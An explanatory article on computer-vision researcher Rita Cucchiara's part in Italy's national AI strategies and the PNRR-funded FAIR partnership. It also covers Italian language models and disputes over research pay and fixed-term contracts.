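# Rita Cucchiara's role in Italy's national AI research programmes and the FAIR partnership

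## Who is Rita Cucchiara, and what part did she play in Italy's AI strategies?

Rita Cucchiara, born in Modena in 1965, is an Italian computer engineer and the rector of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (UNIMORE). She specialises in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, and has more recently worked on models that combine images with language. According to her UNIMORE CV, she earned her degree and doctorate at the University of Bologna, worked at Ferrara from 1993, moved to Modena in 1998 and became a full professor in 2005. She founded AImageLab, UNIMORE's computer-vision laboratory, and directed it from 2000. By March 2025 it had more than 60 researchers, teachers and students. In 2025 the university elected her rector by 565.3 weighted votes to 547.8. She is the first woman to hold the post, and her term began on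 1 November 2025, as focusUnimore reported in *Rita Cucchiara sarà la prossima Rettrice Unimore* (2025). The term runs to 2031.

Outside the university, she is best known for her work on public policy. She belonged to all three expert groups behind Italy's AI strategy documents of 2020, 2021 and 2024. She also sat on the board of the Italian Institute of Technology, a large research foundation, from 2017 to 2025, and joined the board of FAIR, a national partnership for AI research, in 2022.

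### How Italy pays for AI research

Italian public universities get most of their money from an ordinary grant that the state pays every year. The grant covers permanent salaries and running costs, and because it recurs, a university can commit to employing a professor for decades. It favours no particular subject, so a department that wants to grow in AI must compete with other departments for posts or find money elsewhere.

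Two other instruments have confusingly similar names. The PNR, or National Research Programme, is the research ministry's multi-year statement of priorities, and its current edition covers 2021 to 2027. The PNRR, or National Recovery and Resilience Plan, is an investment plan that ends in 2026, with money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. The two plans overlap in one place, since the PNRR put €1.8 billion into a fund for the PNR and for competitive grants in basic research.

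PNRR money was plentiful but temporary. It could pay for doctoral scholarships and fixed-term researchers, but not for permanent chairs after the plan had ended. By 2024 this had become one of the main concerns of Italy's AI strategy.

### Advisory work, 2018 to 2021

Cucchiara's first national role in AI policy was on a panel of high-level experts at the economy ministry, from 2018 to 2020. Her curriculum vitae describes the result as the Italian AI strategy, "then approved in 2020". The government's Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), in its *Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026*, describes the 2020 document as a set of "proposals for an Italian strategy", which fed into the government programme of the following year. AgID's description seems safer than the one in her curriculum vitae.

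In the same period, 2018 to 2021, she directed the Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities that cooperate in computer science. The laboratory is a national network that started in 2018 with the backing of the information and security department in the prime minister's office. By her account, she coordinated the work of 55 universities and more than 1,000 members.

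She then coordinated the panel of AI experts that advised on the PNR 2021–2027. The main volume of the research ministry's *Programma nazionale per la ricerca 2021-2027* names Filippo de Rossi as responsible for drafting it. The expert groups' reflections went into long annexes. The digital annex, the ministry's *Programma Nazionale per la Ricerca 2021-2027* (2020), has a note on its opening pages that the text gives the experts' opinions and "does not represent an official position".

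### The Strategic Programme of 2021

Italy's ministries for research, economic development and digital transition issued the government's *Programma Strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* on 24 November 2021. Its opening page thanks nine people for drafting it: Cucchiara, Barbara Caputo, Isabella Castiglioni, Marco Conti, Juan Carlos de Martin, Fosca Giannotti, Giuseppe Magnifico, Michela Milano and Giovanni Miragliotta.

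The drafters thought well of Italian AI research and poorly of the conditions in which people did it. They listed four weaknesses:

- Laboratories were too small and too scattered, with little money for basic research.
- Few qualified researchers came to Italy from abroad.
- Women made up only 19.6% of AI researchers.
- Italy produced far fewer patents per publication than comparable countries.

This rested on a comparison of spending, in which Italy put 1.45% of its GDP into research and development against an EU average of 2.38%. The drafters added that pay was low because public research bodies had to follow the same salary rules as the rest of the civil service. Their pay comparison covered only doctoral candidates, who received €15,343 in Italy, €17,272 (tax-free) in the United Kingdom, €20,220 in France, €48,027 in Germany and €67,998 in Switzerland, so it does not show how professors'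 pay compared.

The programme's most flattering figure, the number of papers per AI researcher, also needs some care. The drafters counted 739 AI researchers in Italy in 2019 and 3,374 publications, or 4.57 papers each, compared with 2.23 in the United Kingdom, 2.00 in Germany and 1.22 in France. But elsewhere the same document lists 1,167 members for the CINI laboratory alone. The two counts are a year apart, and belonging to a network is a looser commitment than holding a research post. Still, dividing the papers by the larger number lowers Italy's figure to about 2.9, which keeps it ahead of the other three countries but by a much smaller margin.

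On talent, the drafters proposed more doctoral places, grants managed by young researchers themselves, and bilateral projects that would each bring at least one researcher back to Italy at their foreign salary. To prevent a brain drain, they also wanted Italian research chairs in AI, each funding a single lead scientist already working in the country. On research, their largest proposal was a "hub and spoke" structure linking existing centres. The PNRR was to pay for it from €1.61 billion set aside for fifteen large research partnerships. The government would direct one of these at AI, and it became FAIR.

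It is harder to tell how much of this was new money for AI. For almost every talent and research measure, the programme lists only "possible" sources of funding, most of which are open to every discipline. It states, for instance, that the €600 million for young researchers does not specifically target AI. The planned partnership was an exception because the government had chosen its subject in advance.

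### What Cucchiara herself contributed

Nine people drafted the Strategic Programme together, and it does not list who wrote which chapter. Cucchiara's curriculum vitae calls her a "co-drafter", which is consistent with the acknowledgements page, and gives no further detail about her contribution.

Her links to the text are more in its evidence than in its wording. The 19.6% figure for women came from a 2020 survey of members of the CINI laboratory, which she then directed, as did a survey of 110 university spin-offs and start-ups. The drafters also cited a report by a working group of the Italian National Commission for UNESCO in the passage on research funding, and her CV lists her as a member of that commission's high-level group on research and development in 2020 and 2021. Bodies she belonged to therefore supplied part of the diagnosis, so she plausibly influenced it, but their reports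 cannot count as wholly independent support for it.

A measure's subject matter alone does not show which drafter proposed it. For example, one proposal was for a large annotated collection of satellite, land-registry and street images, which developers could use to build computer-vision tools for public offices. This is close to Cucchiara's field, but equally close to that of Caputo, who also works on computer vision.

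### The strategy of 2024

In July 2023 the government's interministerial committee for digital transition decided to revise the programme, and in October the prime minister's office set up a new group of experts. AgID (2024) named the group's fourteen members when it published the final text in July 2024. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, coordinated the group. Cucchiara was the only one of the nine drafters from 2021 in the new group. Authorship is again collective, and a technical secretariat at AgID helped draft the documents.

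The committee again described Italian research favourably. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, far behind China, India and the United States, and Italian groups took part in 12% of European AI projects. The publication total is slightly lower than the one given for 2019, but the two strategies used different databases, so the difference doesn't prove a decline. The weaknesses it identified had shifted towards skills and industry. Italy had the lowest share in the EU of graduates in information and communication technology, at 1.5%, and only 15% of small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project in 2022.

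The larger change concerned the PNRR. The drafters in 2021 had seen it as the answer to a shortage of money, but three years later the committee had to consider what would happen when it ended. PNRR funds had increased the number of AI researchers, in some places considerably, but on fixed-term contracts. In AgID's strategy, the committee warned that this arrangement would probably be "unsustainable" on normal funding once the money ran out, and that the people who would leave were those the plan had trained. It called for an extraordinary plan to hire tenure-track researchers, associate professors and full professors. It cited Germany as a model, crediting it with €500 million in 2024 for 150 new AI professorships.

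The national doctorate in AI, a joint programme of some 60 universities and research bodies, had the same problem. The research ministry had funded its first two yearly intakes, and the PNRR had funded most of the third. The committee asked for at least 40 scholarships a year for each of the doctorate's five branches, or at least 200 in total, when roughly 150 students were enrolling each year.

ChatGPT had also appeared between the two texts. In 2021 the drafters wanted a free, shared collection of Italian-language documents, text and audio, from which others could build language tools. The 2024 committee wanted Italy to build its own large language models, as well as multimodal models that also handle images or sound. These would be based on Italian and aimed at uses such as health care and public administration. The committee conceded that the investment behind such models was often "out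 of scale" for Italy. It proposed funding competing projects, possibly in stages, with a monitoring body deciding which should continue.

The committee wanted to keep and extend FAIR, while examining its problems and redesigning it if necessary. It also proposed a new Foundation for Artificial Intelligence, under the direct control of the prime minister's office, to oversee the whole strategy. In 2021 the ministries had promised only a permanent working group to steer and monitor their programme. The foundation would have had its own fund, carried out the strategy's measures, kept a national register of datasets and models, and reported on progress every year.

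The strategy is much vaguer about costs. The committee did not say what the hiring plan would cost or how many posts it would create, so nobody could later have measured whether the government had kept its promise on hiring. According to the chapter on monitoring, every action has a numerical target, but the descriptions of the six research actions contain none.

### Law 132 and the committee of 2026

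Until 2025 no statute set out how Italy should make its AI strategy, and each government formed its own group. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, published in the *Gazzetta Ufficiale* as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), set a procedure. Under Article 19, the department for digital transition in the prime minister's office prepares and updates the strategy. It must reach agreement with the two national AI authorities, AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency, and consult the ministers for enterprise, research and defence on their own subjects. The interministerial committee for digital transition then approves the strategy at least once every two years.

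For research policy, the result is mixed. The strategy now has a legal basis and a timetable, but the research ministry, one of the three bodies that wrote the 2021 programme, has only a right to be heard. The law also creates a committee to coordinate state guidance to foundations and other bodies working on AI, as a speaker explained in the Senate (2025) debate. This is much less than the experts proposed in 2024, which was a single foundation with money and executive powers.

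On 6 May 2026 the prime minister's office, formally the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, appointed a committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028. Its thirteen members are unpaid and must finish by 31 January 2027. Greco coordinates it again, and four others from the group of fourteen return with him. Caputo, who helped draft the 2021 programme, is back as the defence ministry's nominee. The presidents of the National Research Council (CNR) and the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence are also members.

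Cucchiara is not on the list. The decree gives no reason for leaving anyone out. Her new office cannot be the whole explanation, because Greco is on the list and has been rector of the University of Calabria since 2025, according to the page *Cucchiara Rita* from CRUI, the Italian rectors' conference. Cucchiara could still contribute, since the decree lets the government change the membership and lets the committee call researchers and public bodies to hearings. If she does, outsiders may find it even harder than before to identify her part, because the decree places the committee's work under official secrecy.

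## What is FAIR, and what did Cucchiara do in it?

FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) was a three-year Italian programme of basic AI research. A foundation of the same name ran it from Pisa. The programme is unrelated to Meta's research laboratory, which used the same initials. It carried out the "hub and spoke" plan in the 2021 strategy, and Italy's research ministry (MUR) put €114,493,643.75 of PNRR money into it. Cucchiara sat on the foundation's board, and her laboratory worked on models that combine images with Italian text.

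### From the ministry's call to the foundation

On 15 March 2022 the ministry published call no. 341 for "extended partnerships", large groups of universities, research bodies and companies that would do basic research together. The CNR, a public research body, proposed the partnership for AI. According to the Politecnico di Milano, the CNR worked on the proposal with CINI's national AI laboratory, which Cucchiara had directed until 2021.

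The rest of the timetable comes from a CNR board resolution (2024). In August 2022 the ministry admitted 14 proposals, including FAIR, to the second phase of the call. The founding members signed the foundation's deed on 22 September, and the ministry issued the grant decree on 11 October. Research began in January 2023.

According to *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, the ministry's (MUR's) summary of the proposal, AI had spread mainly in low-risk uses, while hospitals, public offices and safety-critical industries were reluctant to adopt it. The proposers blamed this mostly on a lack of trust, since users knew little about the systems' assumptions or where they failed. They concluded that Italy needed basic research into systems that could recognise their own limits and work with people, rather than more applications of existing methods.

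Of the nine people who drafted the 2021 strategy, Marco Conti became president of FAIR's scientific and technical committee, Fosca Giannotti and Michela Milano became members of that committee, and Cucchiara joined the board. Conti, Giannotti and Milano gave these titles when they signed an open letter in November 2023, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. People who had recommended the partnership therefore helped to run it, which isn't surprising in a small field. Cucchiara, a member of FAIR's board, was also on the 2024 strategy committee, which wanted to keep and extend FAIR.

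### The ten spokes

The foundation was the hub. Ten groups, the spokes, each took one theme and had a lead institution:

| Spoke | Theme | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centred AI | University of Pisa | AI that develops alongside individuals and groups |
| 2 | Integrative AI | Bruno Kessler Foundation, Trento | Combining different methods and disciplines |
| 3 | Resilient AI | University of Naples Federico II | Coping with noisy and uncertain conditions |
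| 4 | Adaptive AI | Politecnico di Milano | Learning while the environment changes |
| 5 | High-quality AI | Sapienza, Rome | Meeting standards for high-risk uses |
| 6 | Symbiotic AI | University of Bari | Better interaction between people and machines |
| 7 | Edge and exascale AI | Politecnico di Torino | Running on tiny devices and on very large systems |
| 8 | Pervasive AI | University of Bologna | Working across many social settings |
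| 9 | Green-aware AI | University of Calabria | Designing for low environmental impact |
| 10 | Sustainable bio-socio-cognitive AI | Italian Institute of Technology, Genoa | Imitating biological systems |

The proposal named Campus Bio-Medico, a private university in Rome, as the leader of Spoke 3. Naples had apparently taken over by the launch, when the organisers listed it among the spokes' locations. The University of Bologna's *FAIR* page also names Naples as the leader.

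Seven "transversal projects" spanned the spokes, covering law and ethics, vision and language, reasoning about individuals and societies, robots and autonomy, data, and (in two projects) the theory of machine learning. The proposers left room for more projects, which became useful once large language models came to dominate the field.

### How the money moved

The FAIR foundation answered to the ministry for the whole programme and was the ministry's only contact. Each spoke coordinated its own research. For example, the Bruno Kessler Foundation (FBK) managed €10 million over three years for Spoke 2, which it shared only with the University of Trento, according to FBK's *The newly established "Fair" foundation will manage 114 million from the PNRR* (2023).

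The partnership could pass money on through "cascade calls", competitions open to outside organisations. MUR budgeted €45.4 million for these, about 40% of the grant. The programme's total cost was €122.04 million, so roughly €7.55 million had to come from other sources.

The grant did not cover all of the foundation's running costs, which included the pay of its board members and auditors. Members paid the rest through an annual fee. The foundation asked them for a total of €460,000 for 2025, according to Sapienza's *Contributo al fondo di gestione Fondazione FAIR* (2025). At an assembly in April 2024, delegates of eleven members, including the CNR and UNIMORE, agreed that the foundation needed the money but could not vote on the fee, because their own governing bodies had not yet approved it.

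### Targets and results

At its launch in March 2023 FAIR had 350 researchers from 25 partners: four research institutions, 14 universities and seven companies. These people already had jobs. Most of the other figures from the launch were plans, and ResearchItaly's *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership*, on the ministry's research portal, repeated several of them:

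- FAIR would recruit 150 fixed-term researchers and 100 doctoral students.
- Women would make up 33% of the people involved, well above their share of Italian AI researchers.
- Some 300 companies would take part after 18 months, and more than 600 by the end.

FBK also reported that specific funds would go to the South and to research by women, but gave no amounts. Three of the ten spokes were based in the South, in Bari, Cosenza and Naples.

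It is difficult to tell how many of these targets FAIR met. In December 2025, FBK's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025) gave 350 researchers and 25 partners, the same numbers as before the recruitment, and no share of women. Bologna names 14 researchers, one research fellow and five doctoral students whom it hired with project funds. A tenth of the national target would be 15 researchers and 10 doctoral students, so Bologna was one researcher short and hired half the doctoral students. But the CNR and the National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN) also belonged to Spoke 8 and may have hired people for it.

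The best figures on companies come from I3P, the start-up incubator of the Politecnico di Torino. Its *Six AI projects supported by the FAIR Acceleration Program 2025* (2025) reported that FAIR's technology-transfer calls had distributed €11.8 million to companies, 26 of which presented their projects at the closing conference. That is far fewer than the 600 companies described as "involved". The comparison is a little unfair, because the organisers never defined "involved", and 93 companies had already sent letters of support before the programme existed. Still, 26 funded projects are better evidence of work done than several hundred expressions of interest.

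The projects were practical and mostly small. They included a tool to help diagnose pulmonary embolism, a hat for people with impaired vision and a system for planning logistics. Six teams of FAIR researchers also pitched ideas for spin-off companies to investors.

Paolo Traverso, who led Spoke 2, gave one of the fuller accounts of an application. The provincial government in Trento wanted to use AI to improve its services, and the team chose tourism. The team's system predicts visitor flows from data, then runs "what-if" analyses to suggest a response, such as more parking. Traverso said local operators could use the tool directly and other regions could adopt it. In its account, FBK does not say how accurate the forecasts were or whether anyone acted on the advice.

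### Cucchiara's board seat and her place in Spoke 8

Cucchiara's UNIMORE CV gives her term on the foundation's board as 2022 to 2025, and a speaker biography on an OECD events site also lists her as a board member. Under the statute, as Sapienza quotes it, the board holds every power not given to another body and proposes the members' fees. The board acted collectively, so her membership makes her partly responsible for its decisions but does not show which ones she proposed or opposed.

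Her research role is less clear, because her university described it in two ways. *Future Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), in the university magazine focusUnimore, names UNIMORE as one of three heads of Spoke 8, with Bologna and INFN, but a few lines later says that UNIMORE took part as an affiliate of the CNR.

The second description is correct. In MUR's summary, Bologna leads Spoke 8, and its only affiliates are the CNR and INFN. UNIMORE and CINI are among the 27 bodies behind the proposal, but neither belongs to a spoke. The other 25 are the partners that FBK named at the launch. UNIMORE was therefore a member of the foundation, with a say in how it was run, but not a research partner in its own name. The foundation set a lower fee for members that did not take part directly in the project.

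UNIMORE's researchers worked through the CNR instead. This fits Cucchiara's affiliation with the CNR's Institute of Informatics and Telematics in Pisa from 2023 to 2025, the same three years as the programme. Conti, the president of FAIR's scientific committee, was the institute's acting director in 2023. The magazine also named Franco Zambonelli as a UNIMORE contact for intelligent agents and Luca Zanni for the mathematics of AI.

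Milano, who directed a centre for human-centred AI at Bologna, was head of Spoke 8. "Pervasive" AI meant systems that support human decisions in many kinds of setting, from processing a sensor's signal to planning for a whole city. APICe's *FAIR-PE01-SP08*, on a University of Bologna research site, sets out three questions:

1. How can a system adapt to different environments and amounts of computing power, and to decisions that take either milliseconds or months?
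2. How can it combine what it learns from data with what human experts already know?
3. How can it understand and generate several kinds of data at once, such as images, video, text and sensor readings?

The researchers planned to test their answers in three areas. For society they chose personalised medicine and a "digital twin" of Bologna, a computer model of the city. For the economy they chose industry and banking, and for culture they chose heritage, education and music.

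The spoke also included social scientists. One work package studied the people who design, adopt and use automated decision systems, and those subject to them, according to *Inequality and Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Bologna's description of a research post. The university's *FAIR* page for its department of political and social sciences lists a 2024 article by Pütz and Esposito, who argue that ChatGPT relies on people to repair its conversations when they go wrong.

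The third question is closest to Cucchiara's field and was the subject of her clearest contribution to FAIR, which she made through a transversal project rather than through Spoke 8 alone.

### Italian language models

None of the ten spokes had large language models as its theme. The ministry had approved the grant a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so FAIR had to add the subject later. By November 2023, Roberto Navigli, a computer scientist at Sapienza, was coordinating a transversal project on an Italian large language model.

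On 5 February 2024, as part of the vision-and-language project, Navigli and Cucchiara held a workshop in Modena on models for Italian text and images, following a first one in Rome. The programme, AImageLab's *Workshop Italian Visual and Language models* (2024), lists Cucchiara as "CNR-UNIMORE", further evidence of the arrangement with the CNR. It includes two prototypes as FAIR results: LLaMAntino, an Italian language model presented by Pierpaolo Basile and Giovanni Semeraro, and MORE, a vision-and-language model presented by Lorenzo Baraldi. The participants also planned a joint position paper on multimodal models.

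Slides from a conference later that year, *Towards an Italian Large Multimodal Language Model* (Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2024), describe what is probably MORE or a successor to it, developed with the University of Trento and a CNR institute. An adapter, a small neural network, converts an image into a form that the language model can process alongside text. The system also searches an external multimedia database for relevant material to use in its answers. This should help with questions that the picture alone cannot settle, such as those about the history of a building in a photograph. To make the model work in Italian, the team fine-tuned it on Italian translations of conversations about images. They trained it on Leonardo, the supercomputer near Bologna, and promised to release it soon.

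The slides describe the method but not how well the model performed. No AImageLab paper acknowledging the FAIR grant has been found, although one may well exist. However, AImageLab's *Research projects* lists FAIR under project number PE00000013, from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025.

That list also includes a partnership from 2016 with Facebook AI Research, which has the same initials and should not be confused with the FAIR partnership. It lists three other PNRR projects separately from FAIR, and their results should not be counted as FAIR's. They are FIT4MedRob on medical robotics, ITSERR on research infrastructure and EcosistER on regional innovation. These are the PNRR projects that Cucchiara's CV mentions under her research, while it mentions FAIR only as a board seat.

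FAIR's main language model was Minerva. FBK called it the first native Italian large language model, meaning that its developers trained it with Italian from the start instead of adapting a finished foreign model. Navigli's talk at the closing conference was to cover its training and later updates, with attention to culture and safety. Other researchers worked on tests of how well language models handle Italian. These tests may prove as useful as Minerva itself, because researchers can keep using them on new models after Minerva is out of date.

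### The 2025 conference and the end of the funding

FAIR presented its results in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025, when Cucchiara had been rector for six weeks. The preliminary programme, Fondazione FAIR's *FAIR General Conference 2025* (2025), lists her on the opening panel about AI and Italy's future, with Gianluigi Greco, Traverso and government representatives. It lists no other speaker from UNIMORE, even in the session on multimodal AI.

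Traverso complained at the event that "Italy is full of pilot projects" and that institutions were reluctant to go beyond experiments. He wanted research to be put to use faster, with public bodies identifying needs and companies turning the results into products. On the last day, the foundation's president, Giuseppe De Pietro, and five others were due to discuss FAIR after the PNRR.

Bologna's project page gives 31 December 2025 as the end of the programme. The foundation did not have to close then, because its purpose also covers "any subsequent funding", according to *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, a page by KDD Lab, a data-science group in Pisa. Under the original proposal, the hub was to develop services and a business plan so that it could survive, and the CNR had already authorised its €20,000 fee for 2026. FBK wrote after the conference that the foundation "continues its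 role as a national infrastructure".

It is unclear what the foundation has done in 2026, or whether it has won new grants. Members' fees could keep an office open, but in 2025 they came to little more than 1% of the roughly €38 million a year that the PNRR had provided.

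## What does Cucchiara say about staffing, pay and the loss of researchers?

Cucchiara thinks Italy has far too few university teachers of AI and keeps losing young researchers to countries with better pay and more secure jobs. She argued this most fully in written evidence to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. In a 2026 newspaper interview, when she was rector, she emphasised pay.

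### The evidence of November 2023

Cucchiara's *Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro nel tempo della AI-based Economy* is dated 15 November 2023, but she must have finished it slightly later, because a footnote mentions the recent events on OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive on 17 November. She signed it as director of UNIMORE's centre for AI research and innovation. She was also on FAIR's board at the time, but mentioned FAIR only briefly, as a network for building national AI systems.

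Most of the evidence is about companies and their workers. Cucchiara expected mid-level jobs to be most at risk, and thought Italy could limit the losses only by quickly teaching people to work with AI. She wanted tax relief and other strong incentives to pay for this. Office staff and factory workers would need training, and managers would need it even more. So would computer scientists, because the dominant technology was less than ten years old.

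But Italy was also short of people to do the teaching. Academic AI was "absolutely undersized", she wrote. It did excellent research and taught its own students well, but had never had special support for teaching posts in computer engineering, computer science or AI. It therefore struggled with what Italians call the "third mission", the work universities do for society beyond research and degree courses, which includes training working adults.

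Young researchers on fixed-term contracts held many of the existing posts. She said they were emigrating "daily", some to other European countries, where economic stability and pay were "orders of magnitude" greater. She concluded that Italy could not run any systematic lifelong learning programme unless it also ran campaigns to hire qualified university teachers, as in France and Germany.

Universities had tried a few such courses. Cucchiara named Modena's AI Academy and a school on AI for industry, funded in 2021 and 2022, at the universities of Modena and Reggio Emilia, Bologna and Ferrara. She did not say how many people attended.

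Cucchiara's argument is weakest where it infers that more professors would lead to more training. A university that gained ten AI lecturers might well use them for research and degree courses, leaving factory managers no better trained. Companies can also do some of the training themselves, and Cucchiara noted elsewhere in her evidence that many manufacturers already did. Her case is stronger for the engineers who build AI systems, since they usually need a university education.

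She also had an interest in the outcome, because she ran a centre in the field that would gain the posts. The experts behind the 2024 strategy asked for much the same thing, but Cucchiara had joined their group a few weeks before she wrote to the deputies, so their agreement is not independent support for her view.

### "Not a problem of vocation"

Cucchiara gave an interview to the national newspaper *La Repubblica* in April 2026, about six months into her term as rector. AImageLab's *Rita Cucchiara's Interview on La Repubblica* (2026), an English summary by her laboratory, quotes her as saying, "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries." She said that people with doctorates often find much better opportunities abroad, and warned that Italy risked losing the expertise it needed. The English wording may differ slightly from what she said in Italian.

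By Cucchiara's account, the shortage exists because Italy trains young researchers and then offers them too little to stay, not because young Italians don't want to do research.

In 2023 she had blamed insecure contracts as well as pay. A hiring campaign creates secure jobs but doesn't raise salaries. Raising them would probably require changing national rules, such as the civil-service pay rules that she and the other drafters had criticised in 2021. A single remark in a summary is not enough to show that she has changed her mind about contracts.

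It is also unclear whether the better opportunities were in universities or in companies. This matters in AI because large technology firms compete with universities for researchers. Italy could try to match a French lecturer's salary but could hardly match whatever an American technology company offered.

Riccardo Asti's career fits the 2023 version of her argument better. He told Giannoli (2026), in *Sistema paradossale investe sui più bravi ma non sa tenerseli*, that he took his doctorate in Italy and then spent seven years in research in Reims and Nice. PNRR money brought him back to a post in Bologna at the end of 2022, and he said he would never have returned without it. The funding ended in February 2026, and he expected to have to leave again because his contract was ending. Asti is a geologist and a campaigner for researchers on temporary contracts, so his case illustrates the problem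 but doesn't show how common it is in AI.

### Testing the claims about pay and emigration

Cucchiara gave no figures for "orders of magnitude", which strictly means a factor of at least a hundred. The best check is the 2021 strategy, which she helped to draft. By its figures, doctoral candidates earned about 1.3 times as much in France as in Italy, 3.1 times as much in Germany and 4.4 times as much in Switzerland. For a difference of even one order of magnitude, or tenfold, a candidate on the Italian figure of €15,343 would have needed an offer of more than €153,000.

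The claim therefore greatly exaggerates the difference in doctoral pay. The gaps with Germany and Switzerland are still big enough to make somebody move, but the gap with France, one of the two countries she held up as a model, is modest. These figures do not settle whether the claim is true for professors or for the people she was mainly writing about, who already had research posts. A ratio of salaries also leaves out the value of a permanent job.

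"Daily" is also hard to take literally, at least for AI alone. One departure every working day would come to about 250 a year, which is about a third of the 739 AI researchers counted nationwide in the 2021 strategy and more than a fifth of the 1,167 members of CINI's AI laboratory. Cucchiara may have meant researchers in every subject, or simply that departures were frequent. Her general point is plausible, because Italian doctoral graduates in science and engineering are particularly inclined to work abroad. However, that tendency does not establish a rate for AI, and a proper estimate would also have to subtract the people who come to Italy or return.

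She gave no details of the French and German campaigns either. The 2024 strategy cited €500 million for 150 new AI professorships in Germany. That is about €3.3 million each, far more than a year's salary, so the money presumably covered several years or also paid for research teams and equipment. If Italy created 150 posts, it would add about a fifth to the 2019 total of 739 researchers.

A campaign of this kind would help young researchers only indirectly. New chairs go to established scientists, some from abroad. They can build groups and hire younger people, but unless the money also covers permanent junior posts, those people may again be on fixed-term contracts. Cucchiara asked for "qualified" teaching staff but did not say how Italy should divide the posts between professors and early-career researchers. Her evidence also does not include how many people the French campaign hired,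 or on what terms.

### When the PNRR contracts ran out

In November 2023 FAIR was in its first year and planned to recruit 150 researchers on fixed-term contracts. Cucchiara was helping to govern a programme that was creating more of the insecure jobs she complained about. The PNRR's terms left FAIR little choice, but the contracts put off the problem for only about three years.

Insecure work in Italian universities is older than the PNRR, as the online newspaper Il Post described in *Perché migliaia di ricercatori universitari perderanno il lavoro* (2025). A reform in 2010 replaced permanent posts for researchers with two types of fixed-term contract, A and B. Only type B could lead to a permanent job, and only for researchers who held a national qualification. Universities also relied heavily on research grants, which were cheap contracts for work on a particular project. Over 15 years,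 the share of university employees on fixed-term contracts rose from about 20% to 42%.

In 2022 parliament passed a law to replace these arrangements with a better-protected research contract and a tenure-track post, both of which cost universities more. The government kept extending the old contracts until early 2025, so the change came just as the PNRR was running out.

CGIL, a trade union confederation, estimated that 9,000 type A contracts and 23,500 research grants had expired or would expire in 2025 and 2026. Il Post reported that the PNRR had paid for just over 2,600 of these. That is 8% of the total, or 29% of the type A contracts if all 2,600 were type A. Most of the expiring jobs were therefore funded by other sources, so the end of the PNRR cannot fully explain why they were ending. The union was campaigning for more hiring, and it counted contracts, so the number of people affected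 may be different.

Davide Clementi, the secretary of ADI, an association of doctoral candidates and graduates, called the PNRR a "completely wasted" opportunity. Universities had hired thousands of people without worrying much about what would happen two or three years later. Researchers' associations expected three main effects:

- Projects would slow down or stop, and new laboratories would stand partly empty.
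- Universities would depend more on work for companies, at the expense of freer research.
- Teaching would suffer, because many temporary researchers give lectures or help students.

The following autumn, about 1,200 temporary researchers at the University of Bologna were at risk of losing their jobs, according to Zazoom's *Bologna l'esercito dei ricercatori precari di Unibo* (2026), a digest of a local newspaper story.

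None of these figures separates AI from other subjects, but FAIR's hiring gives an idea of AI's share. If FAIR hired all 150 researchers it planned to, they would make up less than 6% of the 2,600 jobs that the PNRR paid for. The true share is probably lower, because some of them worked for research bodies outside the universities. The University of Bologna's 15 FAIR researchers would be little more than 1% of the 1,200, even if all of them were still on temporary contracts.

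Asti, the geologist, told Il Post that the labour market could not offer a place to everyone. The outlook is probably better for AI researchers, such as those who train language models, because companies want their skills. But the university still loses them, and may find them harder to replace.

### What the government did

The research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, defended the end of the old contracts as a matter of fairness, saying in August 2024 that the government would not extend grants "without rights and dignity". Her argument is reasonable, because the newer research contract gives people sick leave, holidays, unemployment benefit and better pension contributions, none of which they would have received if universities had kept renewing the cheaper grants.

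Critics objected mainly to the lack of money for better contracts. The government pointed to higher university funding, but Il Post noted that this ignored rising staff costs and prices. Because each job cost more, a university could keep fewer people unless its budget grew at least as fast.

Some rectors were more appreciative. Laura Ramaciotti, rector of the University of Ferrara, thanked Bernini at the *Cerimonia di inaugurazione dell'anno accademico 2025/2026* (2026). She said the rectors' conference and the minister had worked together "continuously and constructively" for months on reforms, including a three-year research fund.

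The 2026 budget law went further for the public research bodies, allowing them to hire researchers and technologists permanently through competitions announced by 31 December 2026. They can reserve up to half of the places for people they recruited for PNRR projects, as the research ministry's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 195* (2026) explains. The measure covers every subject and leaves out the universities, so it is not the plan for AI that the 2024 strategy committee wanted.

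It is also fairly small. The ministry (2026) allotted €7.27 million for 2026, with another €1.45 million a year from 2027, apparently for 276 posts, or about €31,600 a post from 2027. The CNR spends about €73,000 a year per employee, judging by the budget figures in Il Post's *I ricercatori del CNR si sentono più che altro ricercatori di soldi* (2026). New researchers cost less than the average employee, but the research bodies will probably have to add money.

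The CNR has little money to add. Its state grant for 2026 is just over €734 million, about the same as in the two previous years, and 90% of it pays the salaries of some 9,000 employees. Since 2001 it has also had to fund nationally agreed pay rises from its own budget. About €600 million more comes from competitive grants and contracts, but this pays for most of the research. Il Post reported that thousands of people there were still on temporary contracts.

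The CNR has nevertheless announced "579 opportunities" for its PNRR researchers. Its president, Andrea Lenzi, thanked Bernini for her support, and said in another CNR statement that he was counting on certainty of investment and continuity of research. The figure of 579 is about twice the 276 posts that the ministry seems to have funded across all the research bodies, so the CNR is probably also drawing on other money. "Opportunities" could mean permanent jobs, new fixed-term contracts or places in a competition, and the difference would matter a great deal to somebody whose contract was ending.

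USB, a union that represents some of the CNR's temporary staff, warned of 3,000 dismissals and accused the institution of using PNRR calls to spread insecure work. It wanted the CNR to extend every contract to the end of 2026 and make temporary staff permanent, and complained that the CNR and the larger unions preferred competitions. The 579 in the CNR's announcement is less than a fifth of USB's figure, but it covers only temporary staff on PNRR projects, while USB's warning was about temporary staff in general.

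Universities could use their own budgets. The University of Cagliari's *Public Selections for the Recruitment of 17 Fixed-term Tenure Track (RTT) Researcher* offered six-year posts only to type A researchers whose PNRR contracts ended in 2025 or 2026. A tenure-track post can become permanent, so this is an improvement for the 17 people who get one.

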